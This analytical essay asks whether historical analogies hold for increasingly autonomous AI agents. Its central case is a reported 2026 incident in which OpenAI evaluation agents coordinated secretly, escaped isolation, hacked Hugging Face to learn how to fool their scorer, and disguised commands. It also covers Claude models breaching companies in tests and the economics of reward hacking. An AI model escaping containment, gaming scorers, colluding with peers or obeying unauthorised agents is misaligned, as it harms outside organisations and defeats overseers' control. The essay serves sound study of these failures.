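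Langdon Winner objected, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), that a design can settle political questions before any user makes a decision. His best-known example is the low bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep buses, and the poorer people who rode them, away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed that story, but Winner's example of the tomato harvester is better supported. University of California researchers developed the machine, which was too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. No grower chose that outcome when deciding whether to buy a harvester.

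Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, went further and counted objects among the actors in society. One of his examples is the speed bump, which the French call a "sleeping policeman". Engineers install it to do a police officer's job, and it slows drivers down even when nobody is watching.

Winner and Latour show that a technology's effects can come from its designers' decisions, or from many people's decisions combined, instead of from the person using it. That weakens the first claim for almost every technology, but it does little to weaken the second, because a speed bump doesn't move when drivers find another road. Latour's idea of an actor covers both the speed bump and an AI agent, so it can't show what is new about the agent. Unlike the speed bump, an agent can try another way of reaching the same result when somebody blocks the first.

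### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal server, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible.

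OpenAI let three outsiders from METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Cotra's separate summary, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

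Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it, a motive that surprised the investigators. The agents had already found a way to work out the flag for any task, but some had read the paper describing the test and warned in their messages that the scorer might also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

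The episode bears on each of the four claims:

- **A decision to use it.** People at OpenAI decided to run the test, but nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not decided to use the agents at all.
- **No response to countermeasures.** After the agents' activity crashed the shared server on 4 July, OpenAI closed one of their routes and rebuilt the server. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages.
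- **Effects stop with use.** This claim mostly held. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face beat the attack only because many of the agents ceased to exist. The investigators thought that OpenAI had probably ended their test runs without realising what they were doing.
- **Tests show behaviour in use.** OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Here the test made the models look worse than they would be in a product, although the harm it did was real.

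### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that these involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

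Reporters told this story in two ways. Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of a test environment meant to be isolated. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) repeated the company's explanation that a "configuration error" had connected them to the open internet. The second version fits the known facts better, because someone had left the environment open, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out of theirs. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three models operated on the mistaken premise that they were still inside a simulation.

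These cases are therefore weak evidence that Claude models defy their instructions, since breaking into computers was the assigned exercise. They are better evidence that a capable agent turns an ordinary mistake into a break-in. An engineer who leaves a network cable plugged in beside an electric motor does no harm. Anthropic says the Claude models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring it adds for customers. OpenAI's agents also lacked their usual safeguards.

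### Unassigned aims or a badly run test?

People who have studied the Hugging Face attack disagree about what it shows. Cotra sees a dangerous change in what agents pursue. Agents helped their "peers" when doing so did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. In about 7% of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised one command as another. Cotra judges that the attack went more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. This is a personal estimate on an undefined scale, and Cotra acknowledges that these agents made little effort to hide from people.

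A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating or hiding information became useful along the way. Others rejected any talk of aims. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who said that the only intent came from the prompt. Its author, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that laboratories can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them.

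Much of the evidence for blaming the test comes from OpenAI's account. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The company had not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), University of Illinois engineer Daniel Alabi adds that OpenAI judged the model's intent once, at the start, though a long task can create new risks as it goes on.

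But the test alone can't explain what the agents did, because agents in the same test behaved differently. Some read the message board and refused to take part. One stopped because the task didn't authorise an attack on an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It thinks this came from exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

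This last finding suggests a position between the two. No prompt told the agents to form a collective, so in that sense nobody assigned their aims, but OpenAI's training had strengthened the behaviour. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by thezvi, also doesn't choose between them, and describes both a colossal failure of supervision and a misaligned model.

The hundredfold reduction in the later test suggests that better safeguards would prevent most such attacks. The number that still occurred would depend on how many tasks agents carry out. Most everyday tasks also give agents much less reason to attack than an impossible hacking exercise does, but nobody knows how much this affects the attack rate.

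The investigators could not settle the matter. According to Kahn, OpenAI limited their inquiry to the attack itself, did not give them access to the model mainly responsible, and had not kept about 10% of the agents' records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for a fuller inquiry, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR says such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

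### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also defend a version of the assumption that a technology acts only when someone uses it. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". It defines power as the ability to change one's environment, and describes the fear of losing control as a fear of two steps, in which AI becomes more capable and so gains power, and then people can't restrain it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to make a powerful system share human aims (alignment). Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

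They place control between two extremes. One leaves every safety decision to the AI, and the other has a person approve each action, which either wastes the benefit of automation or turns the person into a rubber stamp. In between are methods that engineers already use, such as:

- giving a system only the access its task requires
- making its actions reversible
- stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit
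- having simpler, more reliable programs check its work.

Aligning models plays a small part in this plan, partly because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

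The essay also argues that dangerous systems would fail long before anyone trusted them with important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but the essay calls this an engineering problem and notes that developers can inspect a model's internals and use AI to detect deception.

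The AI Futures Project accepts control as a way to buy time while AI is roughly as capable as people, and agrees that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed that way. But it argues that ordinary computer security depends on facts that would no longer hold with a much more capable AI. A company knows that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, that most attackers will spend only modest resources on attacking it, and that hackers can't overturn the legal system. Spy agencies can't count on such things, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal. On this view, an AI developer should likewise use alignment to make sure its AI is loyal.

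Both sides can find support in the Hugging Face attack. For Kapoor and Narayanan, the most important evidence is that OpenAI had left out several controls they recommend. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with hindsight. According to Kahn, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, also found that AI-written analyses of the logs often missed key details or were wrong.

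Two parts of the thesis fared worse. The first is that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while they develop it, as the newsletter says. OpenAI's model did its damage during development, as did the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. The second is that early misbehaviour leads to shutdown and redesign. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the testing went on. Preventing the attack did not require outwitting a superintelligence. Control depends on organisations acting on warnings, and this warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

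Kapoor and Narayanan still call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war, which Kapoor and Narayanan don't call speculative. It adds that some people dismissed COVID-19 in early March 2020 because its spread beyond China was still unproven. The attack showed that agents can harm outsiders in ways their developers did not intend, so that risk is no longer speculative. But the attack left much of the company's work intact, so it is weak evidence about whether a catastrophe is possible.

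### Animals, firms, markets and employees

If AI agents act without a person deciding on each action, animals and other things that act on their own may be better precedents than machines. Under English and American common law, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A court can decide who pays without deciding what the tiger intended, so a similar rule for AI agents would avoid the argument in Newton's column. The rule makes sense because the keeper chose to have a dangerous animal and controls the cage. Both reasons apply to a company that runs agents on its own servers, but not to the original developer of an open-weight model that strangers run.

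A second inference from animals, that safeguards which worked before will work again, is weaker. Zoos know how high a tiger fence has to be because tigers resemble one another. Successive AI models differ much more, so the safeguards that contained one model are a poor guide to what the next will need.

Firms also do things that no individual member chose, and some are too large for any one person to understand. Societies restrain firms with audits, lawsuits and the power to dissolve them. But a firm acts through people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. Some agents in the July attack did refuse, and one posted its refusal on the message board, but OpenAI discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July, six days after the main attack.

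In financial markets, programs that each do what their owners intended can together cause harm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators then expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite these as a model for AI. A halt works because trades pass through exchanges, which can stop them without first establishing the cause. AI agents have a comparable point of control only while they run on one company's servers.

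Security experts now compare AI agents to employees more often than to any other precedent. Kahn reports that they advise treating agents like potentially rogue staff, with strict permissions and live network monitoring, and notes that employers manage this risk without reading anyone's mind. The comparison is useful for limiting access but less so for deciding which agents to trust, because a person brings the same character and references to a new job, while an updated model may behave differently from the version its reputation is based on.

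### What the economics of delegation would need

Economists have a general theory of employees and others who act on someone's behalf. In principal-agent theory, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose aims differ and whose effort the principal can't fully observe. The principal can monitor the agent, pay for results, or do some of both. An agent tempted to steal an amount G will refrain if

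dF > G,

where d is the chance of getting caught and F is the cost to the agent of the punishment. If G is $5,000 and d is 10%, the punishment has to cost more than $50,000. Losing a good job might be enough.

This applies to an AI agent only if its behaviour responds predictably to rewards and penalties that the principal controls. Nobody has shown that it does during use. A company can stop an agent, but in July some agents accepted an early end to their own runs in order to help others, so stopping them was not a penalty in the usual sense.

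During training the fact does hold, at least roughly, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose honest work earns the reward with probability s. Cheating would earn it with probability c if the scorer never checked, but the scorer catches a cheat with probability d and gives it nothing. Training then favours cheating when

c(1 − d) > s.

If honest work succeeds 80% of the time and unchecked cheating succeeds 90% of the time, the scorer needs to catch only about 11% of cheats to remove the advantage. If a task is impossible, honest work never succeeds, so cheating has the advantage unless the scorer catches every attempt. This may help explain why the agents' discussions concentrated on tasks that no model had solved, although those tasks came from a test rather than training. Developers can change this calculation by rewarding a model for correctly reporting that a task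 is impossible. If such a report earns half the full reward, the scorer has to catch about 44% of cheats. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of scoring.

People respond to badly chosen measures in a similar way. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when the stakes rose. The inference from teachers to AI requires only that something reinforces whatever behaviour raises the measured score, as salaries and jobs did in Chicago and the training algorithm does for a model. It doesn't require models to want anything.

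The theory also assumes that agents know who their principal is. A bank clerk told to transfer money usually knows whether the sender has the authority to order it, and criminals who impersonate chief executives profit when the clerk misjudges this. The agent that resumed its attack after another agent posted "GO" made the same mistake, and wrote in its reasoning that "authorization" had arrived. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

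## Do analogies that hold for today's AI expire as autonomy grows?

If OpenAI's new training works, its next agents will ignore a stranger's "GO", and the comparison with a gullible bank clerk will fit them less well than it fitted the agents of July 2026. The fact that warrants an argument from an older case holds only in a certain domain, as Reynolds's equation holds only for gases in turbulent flow. AI can leave that domain, and the argument then loses its support, or expires.

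An analogy can stop applying to AI either because a developer trains a more capable model or because a user gives an existing model more autonomy. If a firm stops requiring a manager to approve its agent's purchases, inferences that assumed approval no longer apply, but the firm can restore them by requiring approval again. A gain in capability is harder to reverse, especially once somebody has published the model's weights.

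### Lucas's critique and the extrapolator's circle

In the 1970s, economists found that a relationship they had relied on could stop holding. American data from the 1960s showed that inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was low, and some economists concluded that governments could choose lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such relationships reflect decisions people make under existing policies, so they shift when the policies change.

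A simple model, based on earlier work by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, shows how a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation can end when a government tries to use it. Suppose inflation equals the rate people expect plus half a point for every point by which unemployment falls below its normal level. If people expect 2% and the government holds unemployment two points below normal, inflation is 3%. People then expect 3% and ask for higher wages, so the same unemployment brings 4% inflation the next year and 5% the year after. Data from earlier years, when expectations were steady, would have shown a stable trade-off.

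Several regularities in the evidence on AI also depend on behaviour that may change. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, at a time when only people could plan the new layouts. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, but that gap depends on certain companies continuing to publish their weights. A monitor's detection rate describes the agents that developers tested it on, and training later agents against that monitor may teach them to evade it. Relying on the measured rate would then help to make it inaccurate, as in Lucas's example.

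In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a different difficulty, the "extrapolator's circle". Toxicologists test chemicals on rats to learn whether they cause cancer in people. The result is informative only if the chemical works the same way in both species, but a toxicologist who already knew how it works in people wouldn't need to test it on rats.

Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where the two cases are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on peanuts and maize, readily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns it into a compound that damages DNA, and enzymes then neutralise that compound much more effectively in mice than in rats. Scientists can measure this second step in human liver tissue without feeding anyone aflatoxin. Human tissue neutralises the compound poorly, so rats are the better guide for humans.

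The inference from electricity to AI is circular in the same way. To check that firms will reorganise around AI as slowly as they did around electric motors, a forecaster seems to need the answer in advance. Forecasters can measure one step separately, by finding out how much of the reorganising still needs human time. But unlike human livers, which stay the same from one decade to the next, the human share of a job may fall with each new model, so they have to repeat the measurement.

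### Facts that depend on what AI can do

Lucas wanted economists to build on facts that a change of policy would not affect, such as people's tastes and the available technology. For AI, the equivalent is to separate facts that a more capable model would change from facts that it would not.

| Warranting fact | Does it depend on AI's capability? | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A model runs only on chips | No | Nothing in sight |
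| Copying weights costs almost nothing | No | Nothing in sight |
| An outbreak shrinks if each copy leads to fewer than one more | No, although the number of new copies does | Nothing, since it is arithmetic |
| Some decisions need elections, consent or years of observation | Mostly not | New laws |
| Firms reorganise at the pace of their staff | Yes | Agents that do the reorganising |
| Harmful skills take years to learn | Yes | Models that supply the skill |
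| Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | Yes | Models that recognise tests |
| Effects need a human decision to use the technology | Yes, and on the autonomy users allow | Agents that work unattended |

The facts in the last four rows are mostly reassuring. They support the hopes that change will be gradual, that few people can misuse published science, that testing works, and that software stays idle until somebody uses it. A forecaster who forgets that these facts may stop being true is therefore more likely to be too calm than too alarmed.

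A conclusion can stop holding even when the fact that supports it remains true. Every model will still need chips, so whoever controls those chips will be able to stop it. But developers keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires, which weakens the inference that inspectors could find all the sites that matter.

### How the pace depends on the human share

The claim that AI moves at human speed depends on s, the share of a task that needs human time. Suppose AI does the rest of the task 10 times as fast as before. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

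1/(s + (1 − s)/10).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The last column of the table applies it to a change that used to take 30 years.

| Human share (s) | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Years needed instead of 30, at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
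| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 3.3 |

Making AI ten times faster again more than doubles the overall speed when people do a twentieth of the work, but hardly changes it when they do half. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do may therefore differ by about 12 years over how long such a change will take, because one puts s, the share of the work people do, at 0.5 and the other at 0.05.

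The formula assumes the human part stays the same size, but in practice it can grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of the code became a new bottleneck. Suppose writing a change took four hours and reviewing it took one. If AI cuts the writing to 24 minutes, the job takes 1.4 hours instead of five, and review goes from 20% of the time to 71%. If reviewers also have to read more code for each change, the gain is smaller.

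Firms then try to automate the bottleneck. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So s probably falls in steps as people find and remove successive obstacles. Some obstacles will remain however capable AI becomes. Anthropic's examples are learning what a drug does over decades of use and holding an election before the constitution allows it. The inference from electricity may therefore stop holding for software within a few years but remain sound for drug approval.

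### What the indicators measure

METR estimates how long a task AI can handle alone, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic uses METR's figures to trace the growth from March 2024, when Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. The rise in that last year was eightfold, or one doubling every four months.

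These figures are less exact than they look. METR's revised table of January 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 at only 60 minutes. METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. Horizons also describe tasks with a clear end. At the 50% horizon a model fails half the time, so somebody still needs to check its work. The 80% horizon is shorter, though it has grown at about the same rate.

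Time horizons measure what a model could do unattended, but autonomy also depends on what people let it do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that the company's programming agent was also working alone for longer in real use.

Anthropic publishes an automation index for its own research, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, where Claude "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large parts under close direction. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

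IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Two copies of one model may share a bias, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the figure if people had also rated a sample.

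The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research moves. If those tasks had taken 26% of the total time and become 10 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, s would be 0.74 and research would move only 1.3 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

Staff estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. The review adds that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Inferences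 from electricity may therefore need to be reconsidered before AL5.

The work left to people is largely deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested models on this using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point, and a separate copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The models did much worse on another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, winning only about 20% of the time.

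### Is AI research feeding itself yet?

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models can speed it up further, and s could fall quickly in many fields at once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more people or computing power. In simplified notation, their condition is

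r × u × c > 1.

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put c at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency, which halves the compute a given capability needs, adds about 4.5 points. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so r is 1. The loop then sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

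Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped programmers at all. If AI now quadruples output, as Anthropic's staff reported, u is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.087. AI would have had to multiply output by nearly 12 over those 16 points to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

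That conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and repeating their calculation with each one gives very different thresholds.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research (r) | Threshold for u |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.13 |
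| 10 times | 2.10 | 0.07 |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 0.087. This doesn't show that AI research has started to sustain itself, since 0.087 is probably an overestimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But the finding that the loop falls short depends on one poorly known growth rate.

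Lucas's critique applies here too, because u is an average over past models. Cunningham and colleagues think u is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came with the last four of the 16 points, the recent value of u would be ln 2/4, or about 0.17, which is above their threshold. Their method of measuring r also assumes steady growth, which they don't expect to continue if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

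The loop could also weaken after it starts. If a model's compute is split equally between two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law total efficiency can at most double, however good AI gets at that one. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think AI may improve quickly at narrow, easily checked work like optimising code well before it does so at the broader work the economy depends on. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

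Other observers expect less. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that each added agent brings more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Todd judges in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Neither prediction conflicts with the 9% estimate.

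### Would the limits outside AI hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor think their comparison of AI with electricity would still hold even if AI systems succeeded in improving themselves, because the obstacles to AI's spread lie outside the systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* they add that many limits on AI's power should also be external, and that AI developers are nowhere close to self-improvement. In their original essay they observed that AI researchers have long crowded into popular ideas and neglected others, as they did with neural networks for decades.

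They accept that their framework has a limited domain and that parts of it "may have to be revised eventually", but not within the period that people can usefully plan for. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have prepared for factories but not for computers. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They don't say here what observation should prompt a revision, but they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that would cast doubt on their claims.

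Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project reply that the outside limits hardly apply inside the AI companies, where self-improvement would take place and staff already use the newest models. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase gradually, but point out that an exponential curve is gradual too. They also doubt that AI must learn slowly from the real world. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and they attribute the delay to how inefficiently current AI learns from data. They expect a superintelligent AI to work on the outside limits directly, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

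Observing a drug's effects over twenty years takes twenty years, however persuasive an AI is. But a regulator's backlog or a hospital's reluctance depends on people's decisions, which an AI might be able to influence. How long analogies based on such limits hold therefore depends partly on how well AI can persuade people.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reason that chance limits performance at both tasks and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Alexander and colleagues answer that every group thought to have reached the limit of forecasting, from professional pundits to the best individual amateurs to organised teams, was later outperformed. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that new tools, including AI, also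 improve what people can do.

The prediction about persuasion now looks weaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The result doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because giving to charity costs the donor money but is not clearly against the donor's interests. But it undermines the reasoning behind the prediction by showing that skilled people were not close to the limit of how persuasive someone can be.

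The prediction about forecasting has held up better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters. In October 2025 it reported that the best human forecasters still outperformed every model, and projected, with wide uncertainty, that models would match them around the end of 2026. Many of the test's questions are not about geopolitics, so even a tie would not settle whether the prediction was right.

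### Comparisons that may gain support

An analogy can also start to hold as AI becomes more capable. The comparison with computer worms depends on AI being able to copy itself to another machine, which no tested model could do reliably in early 2025. A year later, an Anthropic model did so in most of Palisade's attempts, although the targets were deliberately weak. If capable models keep shrinking, more computers will be able to run them, and the epidemic model will describe AI better than it does today. Lessons about rapid removal would then apply more fully.

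The comparison with employees now supports some conclusions better than it used to, and others less well. Employers usually give new staff narrow, well-defined tasks and widen them as trust grows. Widening them makes sense only if the worker can handle open-ended work. Anthropic says that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. So a firm now has reason to widen an agent's tasks in stages, as it would a person's.

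But employers also rely on managers to notice how their staff behave. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026. Automated systems flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week and passed about 50 to people. Engineers also see some of what their own agents do, but no manager of human staff relies so heavily on software to select what they review. As the number of agents grows, inferences from managing people that depend on a manager's attention will weaken further.

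Political changes can also make an analogy more or less apt. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once both had an interest in it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see the benefit of restraint. If that happened, the treaty of 1968 would become a better guide to AI diplomacy than the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946. Verification would still be difficult, because inspectors would have to look for models that fit on an external drive.
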